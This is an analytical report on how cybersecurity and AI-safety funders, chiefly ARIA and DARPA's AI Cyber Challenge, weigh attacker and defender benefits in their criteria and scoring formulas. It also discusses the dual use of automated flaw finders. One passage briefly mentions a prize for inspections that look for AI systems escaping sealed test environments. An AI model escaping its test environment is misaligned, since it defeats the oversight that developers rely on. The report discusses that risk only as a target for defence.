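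ARIA refuses projects that lack meaningful formal assurances, make vague or inflated claims, have no plausible route to deployment, or offer defensive value that is "marginal as opposed to transformative". It also refuses tools that come without a finished security component. A proposal that does not make AI central is unlikely to win, and this condition can conflict with choosing the best defense. If one team could verify an important gateway by hand in a year, using established methods, and another wanted to verify a less important component with AI, the first might protect more people. ARIA would probably still prefer the second, because the call is meant to test whether AI makes verification practical at scale. This is a legitimate aim for a research agency, but judging the projects later purely by harm prevented would apply a standard that ARIA did not use to choose them.

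Annex A of the call gives the six criteria for ranking blue teams. They have nearly the same names as in 2024 but not the same content:

| Criterion | In 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth shooting for | Adds something unique to the portfolio and could be transformative | Shows good judgment about high-value targets whose verification durably removes classes of attack |
| Differentiated | Differs from what others fund or develop | Uses AI to do what people could not do alone |
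| Well defined | Has a clear, feasible plan and realistic costs | Also states the specification, the attacker and the remaining assumptions |
| Responsible | Identifies ethical, legal and regulatory risks | Also makes honest claims that outsiders can check |
| Motivation and team | Knows the problem and wants to solve it | Also can keep choosing good targets and wants to see the results in use |
| Benefit to the UK | Makes a clear case | Makes a clear case |

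The criterion in the first row reflects ARIA's argument about attackers. A proposal scores well if a proof would end a kind of attack for good, and less well if it would only make the attack rarer. In the second row, the 2024 criterion gave reviewers a direct reason to ask whether someone else would do the work anyway. The 2026 criterion instead concerns applicants' use of AI, though applicants must still describe earlier work and say whether they have sought other money for the same project. Six months before publishing the 2026 call, ARIA cancelled its largest award because AI progress had made it unnecessary. Even so, none of the call's criteria cover whether AI companies or cloud providers would verify the same component themselves.

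### Eight-week sprints

Blue teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, the red team attacks it for one week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees on its next target with ARIA. Work starts in September 2026 and ends in November 2027, which allows at most eight cycles. ARIA chose short cycles because it cannot predict what AI will be able to prove a year ahead.

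Proposals are limited to five pages. They describe the first target in detail and only list candidates for the later ones, which the program director must approve as they come up. ARIA says it is investing mainly in teams. A winning proposal's argument about attackers and defenders may therefore cover only the first eight weeks, and most targets will be chosen in meetings. Evaluating the program would require a record of each target, the alternatives considered and the reasons for the choice. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, but these won't show which targets they turned down.

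The red team must be independent, so no organization can serve on both the red team and a blue team. The red team can watch the blue teams throughout their building weeks and prepare attacks in advance. ARIA wants it to look for gaps in the specification, false assumptions and errors in how a component fits into a larger system, since conventional bugs should be rarer in verified code. This focus makes sense because a proof doesn't protect against these problems. But the red team has one week in each cycle to cover three to five blue teams. If it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a determined attacker with a year would also find nothing. Dalrymple made the same objection to red-teaming AI models in the 2024 thesis.

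ARIA will judge each project by the quality of its specification, the realism of its assumed attacker, the strength of its proof, the remaining assumptions, and the red team's results. It will also consider whether AI greatly extended what the team could do, how practical the component is to run and maintain, and how credible the path to adoption is. ARIA calls adoption by operators of critical systems the program's "ultimate test of success", but the program ends too soon to measure much of it. If a team takes no steps toward using or selling its component within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open release.

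### Who decides

Blue teams submit one proposal, without the concept paper that ARIA usually asks for first. Staff check that it fits the call and look for national security risks and conflicts of interest. Anyone with a conflict must stay out of the decision. The rest of the process follows ARIA's usual procedure, in which expert reviewers advise and the program director selects a portfolio. The director may interview shortlisted teams, and ARIA also considers how diverse the applicants are. ARIA now reviews blue-team proposals in quarterly batches and may make no awards in a given batch.

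Judging the whole portfolio suits security work because the value of one component can depend on another. Three verified SSH servers would be worth little more than one. A verified proof checker, another of ARIA's examples, would protect few people directly, but it would make every proof that relied on it more trustworthy. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any loophole in the checker, so the checker matters more as the other components succeed. Scoring proposals one at a time would probably undervalue it.

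Outsiders can learn little about close decisions from the six criteria, because two directors could apply them to the same proposals and fund different teams. The criteria do make a clearly weak choice harder to defend, such as funding a component that has no users and no way to reach any.

### The three questions in 2024 and 2026

The two versions of the program give almost opposite answers to the three questions about offense-defense reasoning.

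| Question | The 2024 thesis and the calls of 2024–25 | The 2026 thesis and cybersecurity call |
|---|---|---|
| How does the technology change costs for attackers and defenders? | ARIA makes no such argument. | ARIA argues in detail that proofs can remove the attacker's advantage in software. |
| What if attackers use the result? | ARIA warns of misuse of the machine-learning work and demands security and controls on release. | ARIA discusses people who attack the components but not people who use the results to attack others. |
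| Do the answers affect the choice between projects? | Yes, for one award that ARIA never made. | Yes, when reviewers ask whether a target removes a class of attack. |

The omission of misuse from the 2026 call documents is easy to defend for the components, because a criminal gains very little from a better SSH server. Attackers' use of a verified component does little harm, so under the selection rule set out earlier, estimating that harm as zero would rarely change the ranking of proposals.

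The defense is weaker for two other things that ARIA funds, the red team's work and the open tools. The red team must use AI to find flaws and develop attacks at scale, and its methods would also work on other people's software. ARIA asks applicants for this role to identify the risks of their work and propose safeguards, but it does not say who may have the methods afterwards. The open tools are also dual-use. When an attempted proof fails, good tools produce a counterexample, an input for which the code breaks the rule. A developer can use the counterexample to fix the bug, but an attacker who runs the same tools on a widely used open-source program could use it to break in. ARIA need not keep the tools secret, because developers can run them before they release their code and attackers mostly cannot. But this advantage depends on developers running the tools, and most existing software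 has no specification to check against.

### How far the argument holds

ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a team may overlook a route of attack, and that its assumptions may fail when someone installs the component. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, in a widely used implementation of the web encryption protocol TLS, illustrates the first problem. An attacker could send a short message with a false, larger length, and the server would reply with whatever lay next to the message in memory, sometimes including passwords. A valid proof that the server never writes outside its allotted memory would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in how the server read memory. A rule restricting reads would have prevented it, but only if someone had thought to include that rule in the specification.

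This limits how much faster proofs can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified component takes 100 days of work, 80 on proofs and 20 on writing and checking the specification. If AI cuts the proof work by 90%, the total falls to 28 days, but it can't fall below 20 unless the specification work gets faster too. Ammann argues in her thesis that as proofs scale up, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. ARIA is paying for tools to help them, and it asks blue teams how they would make sure that the claim they prove is "the claim that matters in practice". Whether AI improves specifications as quickly as it improves proofs is the most important open question about the program. If it doesn't, attackers will have fewer bugs to exploit but will keep finding cases that nobody specified.

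A second doubt is that attackers can go around a verified component. An attacker who cannot break the SSH server can look for a flaw in the web server on the same machine, so proofs remove the attacker's advantage only when they cover every way in. No one will soon verify all the old software in a hospital or a power station. ARIA's preference for choke points is the best answer to this. In the example of a network with 100 entry points, a verified gateway in front of 80 of them protects the network roughly as well as closing those 80 would, even if the software behind it is full of flaws. The gateway protects less against someone who is already inside, for instance through a stolen password.

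ARIA's estimate of what a solution would be worth needs more caution than its argument. ARIA takes an estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, assumes that 30 to 40% of such losses come from pure cyber, and concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. The percentage comes from two industry reports on security breaches. If they count incidents, the share of losses could be quite different, because one large fraud can cost more than a thousand small break-ins. ARIA also describes the 30 to 40% as attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception, or suppliers. That description still includes attacks on wrongly configured systems, which ARIA excludes from pure cyber elsewhere in the call, so the share that proofs could address may be smaller.

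A trillion pounds is also the value of solving the whole problem, which a handful of components will not do. Suppose that pure cyber costs £1.75 trillion a year, that the funded components could block the attacks behind a tenth of that cost, that half of the relevant organizations install them, and that a third of the blocked attackers succeed by other means, such as phishing. The benefit is then 1.75 trillion × 0.1 × 0.5 × 2/3, or about £58bn a year. These inputs are guesses, and probably generous ones for so few teams. But even a thousandth of the result would be £58m a year, almost three times what ARIA is spending on the call.

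The case for the call therefore does not depend on the trillion, which also does not help reviewers choose between proposals because every blue team could cite it. The tenth and the half vary by component. If reviewers had to estimate them for the SSH server and the agent runtime, they would have a reason to prefer one, and ARIA would have a figure to check once the components were in use.

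## Scoring rules: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

ARIA's program director can compare proposals after reading them, but DARPA had to define good defense before it had seen a finished system, in a scoring formula that a computer could apply to every entry. It has done this for two contests between cyber reasoning systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025). Teams earned points for attacking each other in the 2016 final, but not in the later contest.

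### Points for attacking rivals

Teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge built systems that worked on compiled programs. For each program, a system had to produce a repaired replacement and, if it could, a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the formula they designed:

score = availability × security × evaluation

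The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the replacement program failed tests or used much more time or memory than the original. Without it, a team could have earned a high security score by submitting a program that did nothing. The security score was higher if the replacement withstood attacks, and the evaluation score was higher if the system proved that a flaw existed. The designers multiplied the scores so that no team could win by doing only one part well.

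In the qualifying round, the systems did not attack each other directly. The security score was 0 unless the replacement stopped at least one of the organizers' prepared attacks, and 2 if it stopped every attack from the organizers and other teams. The organizers relied mainly on their own attacks because anyone could enter online, and a team might have registered fake rivals whose attacks it already knew how to block.

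Seven systems reached the final, which lasted 96 rounds. Each system could now download its rivals' replacements, search them for remaining flaws and attack a chosen rival. An attack succeeded only if it controlled two of the processor's registers, to represent running the attacker's own code, or read four bytes from a special page of memory, to represent stealing a secret. Crashing the program was no longer enough. The security score was 1 if any rival's attack succeeded and 2 otherwise. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of rivals that the system had successfully attacked. A system that kept its own program safe and successfully attacked three of its six rivals would score 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 for that program in that round.

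These are the scores for four strategies, assuming that replacements work perfectly:

| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final, against one rival that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the program and prove the flaw | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the final, a team that only attacked could score as high as one that also repaired its programs, at least until a rival copied the attack from network traffic and used it against that team. One team wrote attacks that put the victim's program into an endless loop, probably because the organizers deducted points for slow services. The contest was meant to promote automated defense, but the scoring formula gave teams good reasons to improve their attacks.

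The rules also penalized repairs. A system that replaced a program scored 0 for it in that round, because the organizers wanted to imitate the harm caused by downtime. Suppose a rival can break into a program every round. Leaving the program alone earns 1 point per round, while repairing it earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so repairing gives a higher total only from the third round on. If no rival has an attack, the repair loses 2 points with no later gain.

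In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to calculate that an idle system would have scored 258,500 in the final, enough for third place and $750,000. The calculation assumes that an attack would have worked on the idle system only if it worked on some rival. The true score may be lower, since some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already repaired the flaw. Fuzyll attributes the result more to the difficulty of the problem than to poor design, but also notes that in the final the organizers no longer tested replacements against flaws they already knew about. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they did test for known flaws, and a system that submitted nothing scored nothing.

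### What earned points in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, each system worked separately on the same software and sent its results to a scoring server. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study whose co-authors include some of the organizers, suggest that future contests could let systems attack competitors' patches. Teams in the 2025 final could submit four things:

| Submission | What the team provides | Points |
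|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Judgment of a static-analysis report | A verdict on whether an automated warning about the code describes a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A claim that a proof, a patch or a warning concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

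The first three lose value with time. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), which uses the contest's abbreviation in its title, gives the share of the full points that a team keeps:

share kept = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

A team keeps all the points for an immediate submission, three quarters of them for one made halfway through the window, and half for one made at the last minute. For a static-analysis report, the clock starts when the organizers send it. Even a last-minute patch earns 3 points, more than the 2 points for an immediate proof.

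A team receives half the combined value of its proof and patch for a correct bundle, plus 1 to 3 points if it also matches them to a warning from the organizers. The maximum is 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. If any part of the bundle is wrong, the team loses the bundle's value. Zhang and colleagues put the lowest possible score at −7, but the formula in the guide gives −4, because the matching bonus is zero for a wrong bundle.

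A patch has to build, pass the program's functional tests and remove at least one known flaw. It counts as removing a flaw only if it stops every crash that any team or the organizers have found for that flaw, so a team cannot succeed by blocking a single input. As in 2016, each team's patches must withstand what rivals discover, but no team gains by damaging another's system.

The organizers also banned "Superman defenses", meaning unrealistic patches that hide a flaw, such as deleting every instruction that frees memory so that a program can't free the same memory twice. DARPA reserved the right to audit results and add rules at any time, and it warned teams against exploiting loopholes in the formula.

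### The accuracy multiplier

DARPA multiplied each team's total on a challenge by a number that depends on *r*, the share of the team's counted submissions that were correct:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

At 50% accuracy the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a reduction of about 6%. At 40% it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, a reduction of about 13%. These match the reductions Zhang and colleagues report.

Proofs that do not reproduce a crash, patches that fail to build or fix nothing, extra patches for a flaw the team has already fixed, and incorrect bundles all count as wrong. Working duplicate proofs do not. DARPA also chose not to count patches that build but fail the functional tests as wrong, because developers normally revise their patches after seeing test results.

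Suppose a system finds one flaw and patches it halfway through the window. It earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points for the proof and 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for the patch. Linking the two correctly in a bundle adds half of 6, or 3, for a total of 9. The team's other submissions on the same challenge then determine how much of that it keeps:

| Accuracy on the challenge | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9.00 |
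| 50% | 0.9375 | 8.44 |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 7.83 |
| 10% | 0.3439 | 3.10 |

The proof, patch and bundle are three correct submissions, so three wrong ones would lower accuracy to 50%, four or five to about 40%, and 27 to 10%. Linking the proof to a valid patch for a different flaw would lower the score much more than a few wrong submissions would. The team would lose the 3 points instead of gaining them, and its score would fall from 9 to about 3.

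### Developer time as the measure

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers set the points by how much developer time a submission saves, or wastes when it is wrong. A patch earns the most points because it fixes the problem, while a proof only shows that the problem exists. Judging a warning that another tool has already raised saves less time. Bundles have the widest range of points because a correctly linked proof and patch let a developer skip most of the sorting, while a wrong link may lead the developer to spend hours on a patch that does not fix the reported flaw.

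DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) gives a related reason for emphasizing repair, which was to make people more likely to accept the systems after the contest. It cites an estimate that organizations took an average of 205 days to fix critical vulnerabilities. The 2025 guide says the organizers wanted to help the maintainers of open-source software and the people who contribute code to it. Neither guide bases the weights on the costs a system imposes on attackers.

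The goals of saving developers' time and helping defenders more than attackers often favor the same choice. Repair was the slow part of the defender's work in the earlier invented example, and attackers have little use for a machine that writes patches. Awarding three times as many points for a patch as for a proof therefore steers teams toward work that favors defenders. A system that instantly finds six flaws and repairs none earns 12 points, the same as one that instantly finds and repairs a single flaw and correctly links the proof to the patch.

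DARPA gave every patch the same maximum of 6 points, whether the flaw would let an intruder take over a hospital server or only crash an image viewer. In 2024 DARPA said that it valued all flaws equally to keep the scoring neutral. Equal points are also simple and hard to dispute. But if one system instantly repairs five minor flaws and another instantly repairs four severe ones, the first earns 30 points for its patches and the second 24, although the second has probably protected people better. A severe flaw may take a developer no longer to patch than a minor one, so measuring developer time would not capture the difference in severity either.

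The accuracy multiplier also penalizes bad submissions less than a developer would. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to check each submission. If a team sends three bad submissions along with three useful ones, the checking time doubles from three hours to six, but the team loses only 6% of its points. Zhang and colleagues explain the shape of the curve as a balance between practicality and letting teams explore new techniques. That is reasonable in a research contest, though it gives teams little reason to be as accurate as a busy volunteer maintainer would want.

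### Which software, and on what terms

The choice of software also favored defense, because a patching system is more valuable if it works on programs that many people depend on. The organizers chose open-source software that matters to critical infrastructure and healthcare. The scored part of the final used 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. They included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers. The smallest project had about 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million.

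The organizers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source programs with unusual inputs, after adding some projects to the service for the contest. They wrote most of the 63 known flaws by hand, modeling them on past bugs, so that AI models could not recall them from their training data. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change, since developers have to check both.

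The emphasis on healthcare was weaker in the scoring than in the list of projects. Three of the Java projects handle medical images or health data, but none of them contains any of the 63 known flaws inventoried by Zhang and colleagues. A team could earn points for proofs and patches there only by finding a flaw the organizers did not know about. These projects tested the systems on real medical software, but a team could do well overall without finding a flaw in it.

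DARPA also limited what counted as a flaw. An input had to cause a crash through a harness, a small test program that the organizers supplied. This let a computer check each claim, but it excluded many mistakes that matter in practice, such as a hospital system letting one patient read another's records, which may never cause a crash. The organizers did not score the five challenges that had no harness.

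The crash rule probably favors defense in one respect. The 2016 final required a system to turn a flaw into something close to a working attack, but the AI Cyber Challenge required only a crash. Teams had no reason to build systems that could take control of a computer, so the systems they released are less useful to an attacker than their 2016 counterparts would be. An attacker would still have to work out how to turn a crash into control of the computer, although a list of crashes in a popular program would be a good start.

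The open-source requirement covers "all source code and artifacts", including AI models, according to the contest rules quoted in the 2025 guide. A team that trained its own model had to release the weights under a license that let others use and reproduce the model. The team had to give the organizers access to the training data but did not have to publish it. DARPA (2025) explains that open release should make the technology available sooner to security specialists and software developers.

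### What changed after the semifinal

The semifinal in August 2024 had a different formula. DARPA multiplied a team's combined score for finding and patching flaws by an accuracy term and by a diversity term, which rose from 1 to 2 as the system handled more kinds of flaw. The combined score was:

α × log₁₀(1 + flaws found ÷ α) + β × flaws patched

Here α and β are constants that the organizers set. Each additional discovery earned a team fewer points than the one before, while every patch earned the same number. If α were 10, for example, finding 10 flaws would earn about 3.0 points and finding 20 would earn about 4.8.

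In the final, DARPA gave every discovery the same value apart from time decay. This is easier to understand, but it removed a limit on how far a team could get by finding flaws alone. The organizers also changed other rules:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that could earn points | Only for flaws the team's own system had found | For any flaw that a team or the organizers had found |
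| AI models | Commercial models that DARPA designated | Also the team's own models, with DARPA's approval |
| AI budget per team | $100 per challenge | $50,000 in total |
| Computing | A fixed set of machines | $85,000 to spend as the team chose |
| Tasks | Recent changes to a program | Recent changes, whole programs and static-analysis reports |

In the final, a system could earn full points for a patch without producing its own proof of the flaw. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rule changed because the earlier version had disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The change was a clear improvement for defenders, since maintainers often hear about a flaw from someone else and need help fixing it.

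The organizers had banned custom models from the semifinal to see what general-purpose commercial models could do and to give all teams equal resources. With only seven teams left, they could support more freedom for each team. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, a post by Trail of Bits, a security company that reached the final, describes the new conditions as closer to those of practical security tools. The organizers moved to OSS-Fuzz because preparing each semifinal project separately had taken too much engineering work. They also held three unscored rounds before the final so teams and organizers could find problems in their systems.

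DARPA made some changes earlier, after inviting public comments on its draft. In March 2024 it dropped the points for tidy code, among other things, so that teams would concentrate on finding and fixing flaws. A funder that publishes its scoring formula early can learn that it is measuring the wrong thing before teams spend a year optimizing for it.

### Getting into the contest

Zhang and colleagues count 42 teams in the semifinal. Building a system that could compete was expensive, which might have kept out everyone except large companies and well-funded universities. DARPA gave Trail of Bits $1m for the contest before the semifinal, and set aside $7m for small businesses, enough for seven awards of that size.

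An award made before scoring works more like a grant than a prize, because the funder has to judge what a company might build and cannot use the scoring formula. Even when the prize rules are completely open, they don't explain why some companies got help with the cost of entry. An evaluation of the contest therefore needs the reasons for those awards as well as the scores.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave each finalist $50,000 in model credits for development, and DARPA provided $100,000 of cloud computing. These contributions let small teams test their ideas at a scale they could not have paid for, but also favored approaches that depend on commercial models. Zhang and colleagues found that the contest gave teams little incentive to invest in open-source models, which would be cheaper for many maintainers to run.

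### Attackers in the rules

DARPA answered some of the three questions for a funder more fully than others. On speed and cost, it made a claim about defenders but not about attackers. Andrew Carney, the program manager, said DARPA wanted systems that would help software defenders outpace their adversaries, and that the semifinal systems had produced patches in minutes at a fraction of the cost of existing methods. To complete the argument, DARPA would have had to say how much faster the same systems would let attackers find flaws, and compare that with the gain for defenders.

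Under the rules, the organizers would privately report any previously unknown flaw that a system found in real software, so that maintainers could fix it before attackers used it. The scoring guides set no conditions on who may use the released systems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone could adapt the systems to write attacks, but they answer that the systems also repair flaws, so defenders can find and fix problems before criminals exploit them.

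Their answer depends on defenders running the systems before attackers do. The finalists spent up to hundreds of dollars on each challenge and used large cloud installations, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers with no budget. A criminal group that expects to earn money from a break-in may find the cost easier to justify. Companies and foundations that support important open-source projects can pay for scans, though. The patches also help only the people who install them, and the scoring formula gave no points for installation.

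The formula distinguished between entries on the basis of developer time. It ranked a system that repairs flaws above one that only finds them. It had no term for how much attackers would gain from a system, so it could not favor a flaw finder that would help them less. Under the selection rule set out earlier, the patch points and the choice of software stand in for harm prevented, but nothing represents harm added by attackers or the chance that someone would have built the system anyway.

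DARPA had used a stricter rule in the qualifying round of its earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, where a team that proved a flaw but failed to repair it scored 0. A similar rule in 2025 would have given points for a proof only when the same team supplied a working patch. In the worked example, the team that did both would still earn 9 points, and a team that only found the flaw would earn nothing instead of 1.5. Teams that are good at discovery would have submitted fewer proofs, which would have left the organizers with fewer to use in testing everyone's patches. Which rule is better for defenders depends largely on how much a better flaw finder helps attackers, and neither scoring guide contains an estimate of that.

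## Published criteria of philanthropic and company funds

DARPA had to turn its idea of good defense into a formula. Private funders rarely need one because a few people can read and debate every application. They usually publish a short list of criteria, or just the questions that interest them, and let a donor, panel or investor compare the projects. The startup investor Entrepreneurs First built a program around d/acc and named it after the idea. The Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support much of the same work for other reasons.

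### Funding that starts from d/acc

In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) quotes Buterin's essay and invites founders to start companies that protect people from pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. Clifford, who had spent his career at Entrepreneurs First and more recently also worked at ARIA, planned to run the London program himself. In his view, either governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or engineers can "strengthen the shield".

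Entrepreneurs First chooses people before they have a company. It pays their living costs for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas. It can then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, which values the company at about $1.56m, and another $125,000 that converts into shares later. Clifford also considered a few teams that were already building something.

Instead of criteria, Clifford listed five questions, such as what would help prevent or detect another pandemic and what would preserve a shared sense of reality when false information is everywhere. Entrepreneurs First tells applicants to its programs that it has no set criteria for founders and does not look for particular achievements, which is reasonable when there is no project to assess. An argument about attackers and defenders could first affect the investment decision 12 weeks later, when the founders have an idea. Clifford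 gives the price of that investment but does not say how he would decide whether to make it.

Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and gives missile defense as one example. It is a poor example because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, partly out of concern that a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. He also asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with stronger cyber capabilities. Some of those tools would strengthen central authorities, which d/acc is meant to avoid. The program's name refers only to the defensive part of d/acc, not the decentralized and democratic parts.

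An investor also needs companies that can make money, so a free tool for volunteers who cannot pay is a bad fit. If a product can attract investors, someone else might have funded it anyway. The best reply to this concern is that Entrepreneurs First supports people before they have an idea, when few other investors would, so it can influence what they work on.

Buterin's own $45m commitment is harder to assess. According to Open Source For You, it is for technology that protects privacy and does not require users to trust any supplier. That description is too broad to help choose between, say, a secure phone and a secure server. The field also has its own dual-use problem, because a phone that nobody can break into hides a criminal's messages from the police. Buterin would probably accept that drawback, because he regards governments as one source of the danger. Outsiders will see what he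 funded, but they will not be able to check his reasoning unless he publishes it for each choice.

### The Foresight Institute

Applicants to the institute's AI safety program competed on five criteria, according to Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025):

- The project could reduce existential risk from AI, and soon.
- The team can reach concrete milestones within one to three years, because the institute expects human-level AI before long.
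- The project fits one of four areas: security, neurotechnology, safe interaction among many AI systems, or automated research and forecasting.
- The team has the skills, experience and resources to do the work.
- The project could have a very large effect, even if it is speculative.

In its call for security projects, the Foresight Institute also said it preferred work that automates defense to keep up with AI-supported attacks, and infrastructure that prevents an unhealthy concentration of control. Together, these preferences are close to Buterin's d/acc program, although the institute did not use that term. Its reason for funding security was that people defending against one problem at a time cannot match the speed and scale of automated attacks.

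That reason applies to the whole field, and the five criteria do not use it to compare projects. Suppose one team could finish a flaw finder in a year and another needs four years for a verified component. The second criterion favors the flaw finder, and none of the five accounts for the chance that companies would build it anyway. There is still a good argument for emphasizing speed, because if very capable AI arrives in three years, a component that takes four will miss the period when people need it most.

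The last criterion also uses "risk" without specifying the kind. It probably means the risk that a project fails, which a charitable funder can accept. A reviewer who also counted the risk that a project succeeds and then helps criminals could end up favoring dangerous projects. Before paying, the institute checks an applicant's criminal proceedings, bankruptcies, budget, corporate documents, and connections to the institute's own staff and affairs. Those checks can catch fraud and some conflicts of interest, but they would not stop an honest team from publishing a tool that attackers want.

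Grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and the institute aimed to decide within about two or three months. Recipients report twice a year on progress toward agreed milestones, and the institute can hold back later payments on large grants if recipients miss them. Milestones track whether a team did what it promised, so they measure whether the result helped defenders only if the plan includes that.

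The institute then moved away from security. A notice on the security call warned that the program was changing focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects that quarter. Foresight Institute's *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, which announced two shared workplaces with grants and computing attached, still listed "AI for Security" as its first area. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call with a deadline of 31 October 2026, does not list it as a separate area. That call covers computers that individuals or communities own themselves, ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, and AI-driven work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. The institute says it chose areas that are largely neglected and that it is especially suited to fund. It may have removed security as a separate area because other funders had taken it up, which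 would be sensible, but it does not give that as the reason.

The newer call keeps the five criteria and adds two. Teams should use AI to do work that would otherwise take a large staff, and they must release their code, data and other outputs as open source. The institute also strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at its hubs.

The open-source rule supports decentralization but has no stated exception for dangerous results. This matters more in biology and nanotechnology than in most software, because defenders cannot fix a vulnerability in the human body with a software update. ARIA's machine-learning calls instead required applicants to show a sound process for deciding what to release.

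### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first need a "speculation grant", an early award from one of a group of trusted people whom Jaan Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has picked. The fund's recommenders then estimate how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant. The people who award speculation grants can remain anonymous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was one of them, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities "in any way I see fit", ideally with some connection to the survival of civilization.

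Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants arrive within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. According to the fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. An application therefore usually needs one to be evaluated, and the people who award these grants have a great deal of influence over which applications the recommenders see.

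In the full round, recommenders revise their estimates as they discuss the applications. Tallinn separately estimates how much good it would do to let each recommender direct more money. The algorithm uses both sets of estimates. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, and the fund added a simulated recommender whose estimates were the average of the other recommenders' estimates.

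Averaging the recommenders' ratings can favor different projects than letting each recommender spend a share of the money. Suppose three recommenders rate a verified proof checker 9, 0 and 0, because only the first understands why it matters, and all rate a training course for hospital staff 4. The simulated recommender, which uses the average, ranks the course higher, at 4 to 3. The first recommender, spending her own share, prefers the proof checker. In 2025 the simulated recommender accounted for $3.58m of the $34.33m that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, or about a tenth, so individual preferences had much more influence than the average rating.

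This method is good for finding valuable work that most people overlook, including specialized defensive tools, but weaker for stopping harmful work. If two recommenders thought that an automated attack tool would do more harm than good and the third disagreed, the third could still fund it. The fund's account of the 2025 round gives recommenders no veto, although Tallinn's final adjustments could serve as one. A funder of dual-use technology could keep the independent budgets and add a rule that any recommender can send a project to a misuse specialist before it is funded.

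Tallinn's published priorities guide the assessors, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says assessors may support work outside those priorities and sometimes will. Two specialized tracks have their own themes. The Freedom Track covers ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom, which overlaps with the decentralized and democratic parts of d/acc. The Fairness Track covers ways that AI can help people with little power. A recommender's estimate covers all the good an organization might do, so it can account for harm from misuse, but the final number doesn't show whether it does.

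The fund has also given more than it estimated. It expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2m to $4m in 2025, but they directed $13.99m. The main round of 2026 came to $63.64m, more than twice the top of the estimate, with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joining Tallinn as a funder. A project that the fund rejected one year might have won funding the next with the same application, so a rejection is weak evidence against a project.

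Applicants can improve their chances by accepting part of the money as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only as other donors contribute. A $100,000 pledge at a rate of 0.5 requires $200,000 from others. In 2025 the algorithm gave credit for the effect of that outside money, and about $9.7m of the recommended funding was in pledges. Matching brings in new donors, but some of their money would have gone to other good causes, so counting all of it as a gain overstates the benefit. Matching also favors organizations that are good at raising money, which maintainers of obscure software usually are not.

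The fund's sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, uses a prize when it knows exactly what it wants. It offers $5m to $20m for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI developers to look for security risks, such as leaks and AI systems escaping sealed test environments. Tallinn guarantees $5m and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5m, which would bring the total to $20m. This is the most specific defensive goal that any of these private funders has set.

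### Choosing a cause before choosing a project

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks. Under its old name, it said it looked for causes that affect many people deeply, that other large donors neglect, and in which a funder has a clear way to make progress.

Two of these criteria correspond to parts of the selection rule set out earlier. The number of people affected bears on how much harm a project could prevent, and neglect bears on whether the work would happen anyway. But a project in a neglected cause may not itself be neglected. For example, few donors may pay for hospital security, but a large software company may be about to release a free tool for it. A project can also be neglected within a well-funded cause. Cybersecurity attracts a great deal of commercial money, but almost none of it goes to proofs about old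 file-transfer software. A funder that considers only causes would pass over that work.

None of the three criteria covers misuse. This matters little for most global health work, because goods such as mosquito nets are of no use to criminals. But misuse can determine whether a grant for research on pandemics or software flaws does good, so a funder that chooses one of these causes needs another test for the projects within it.

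### Choosing whom to equip

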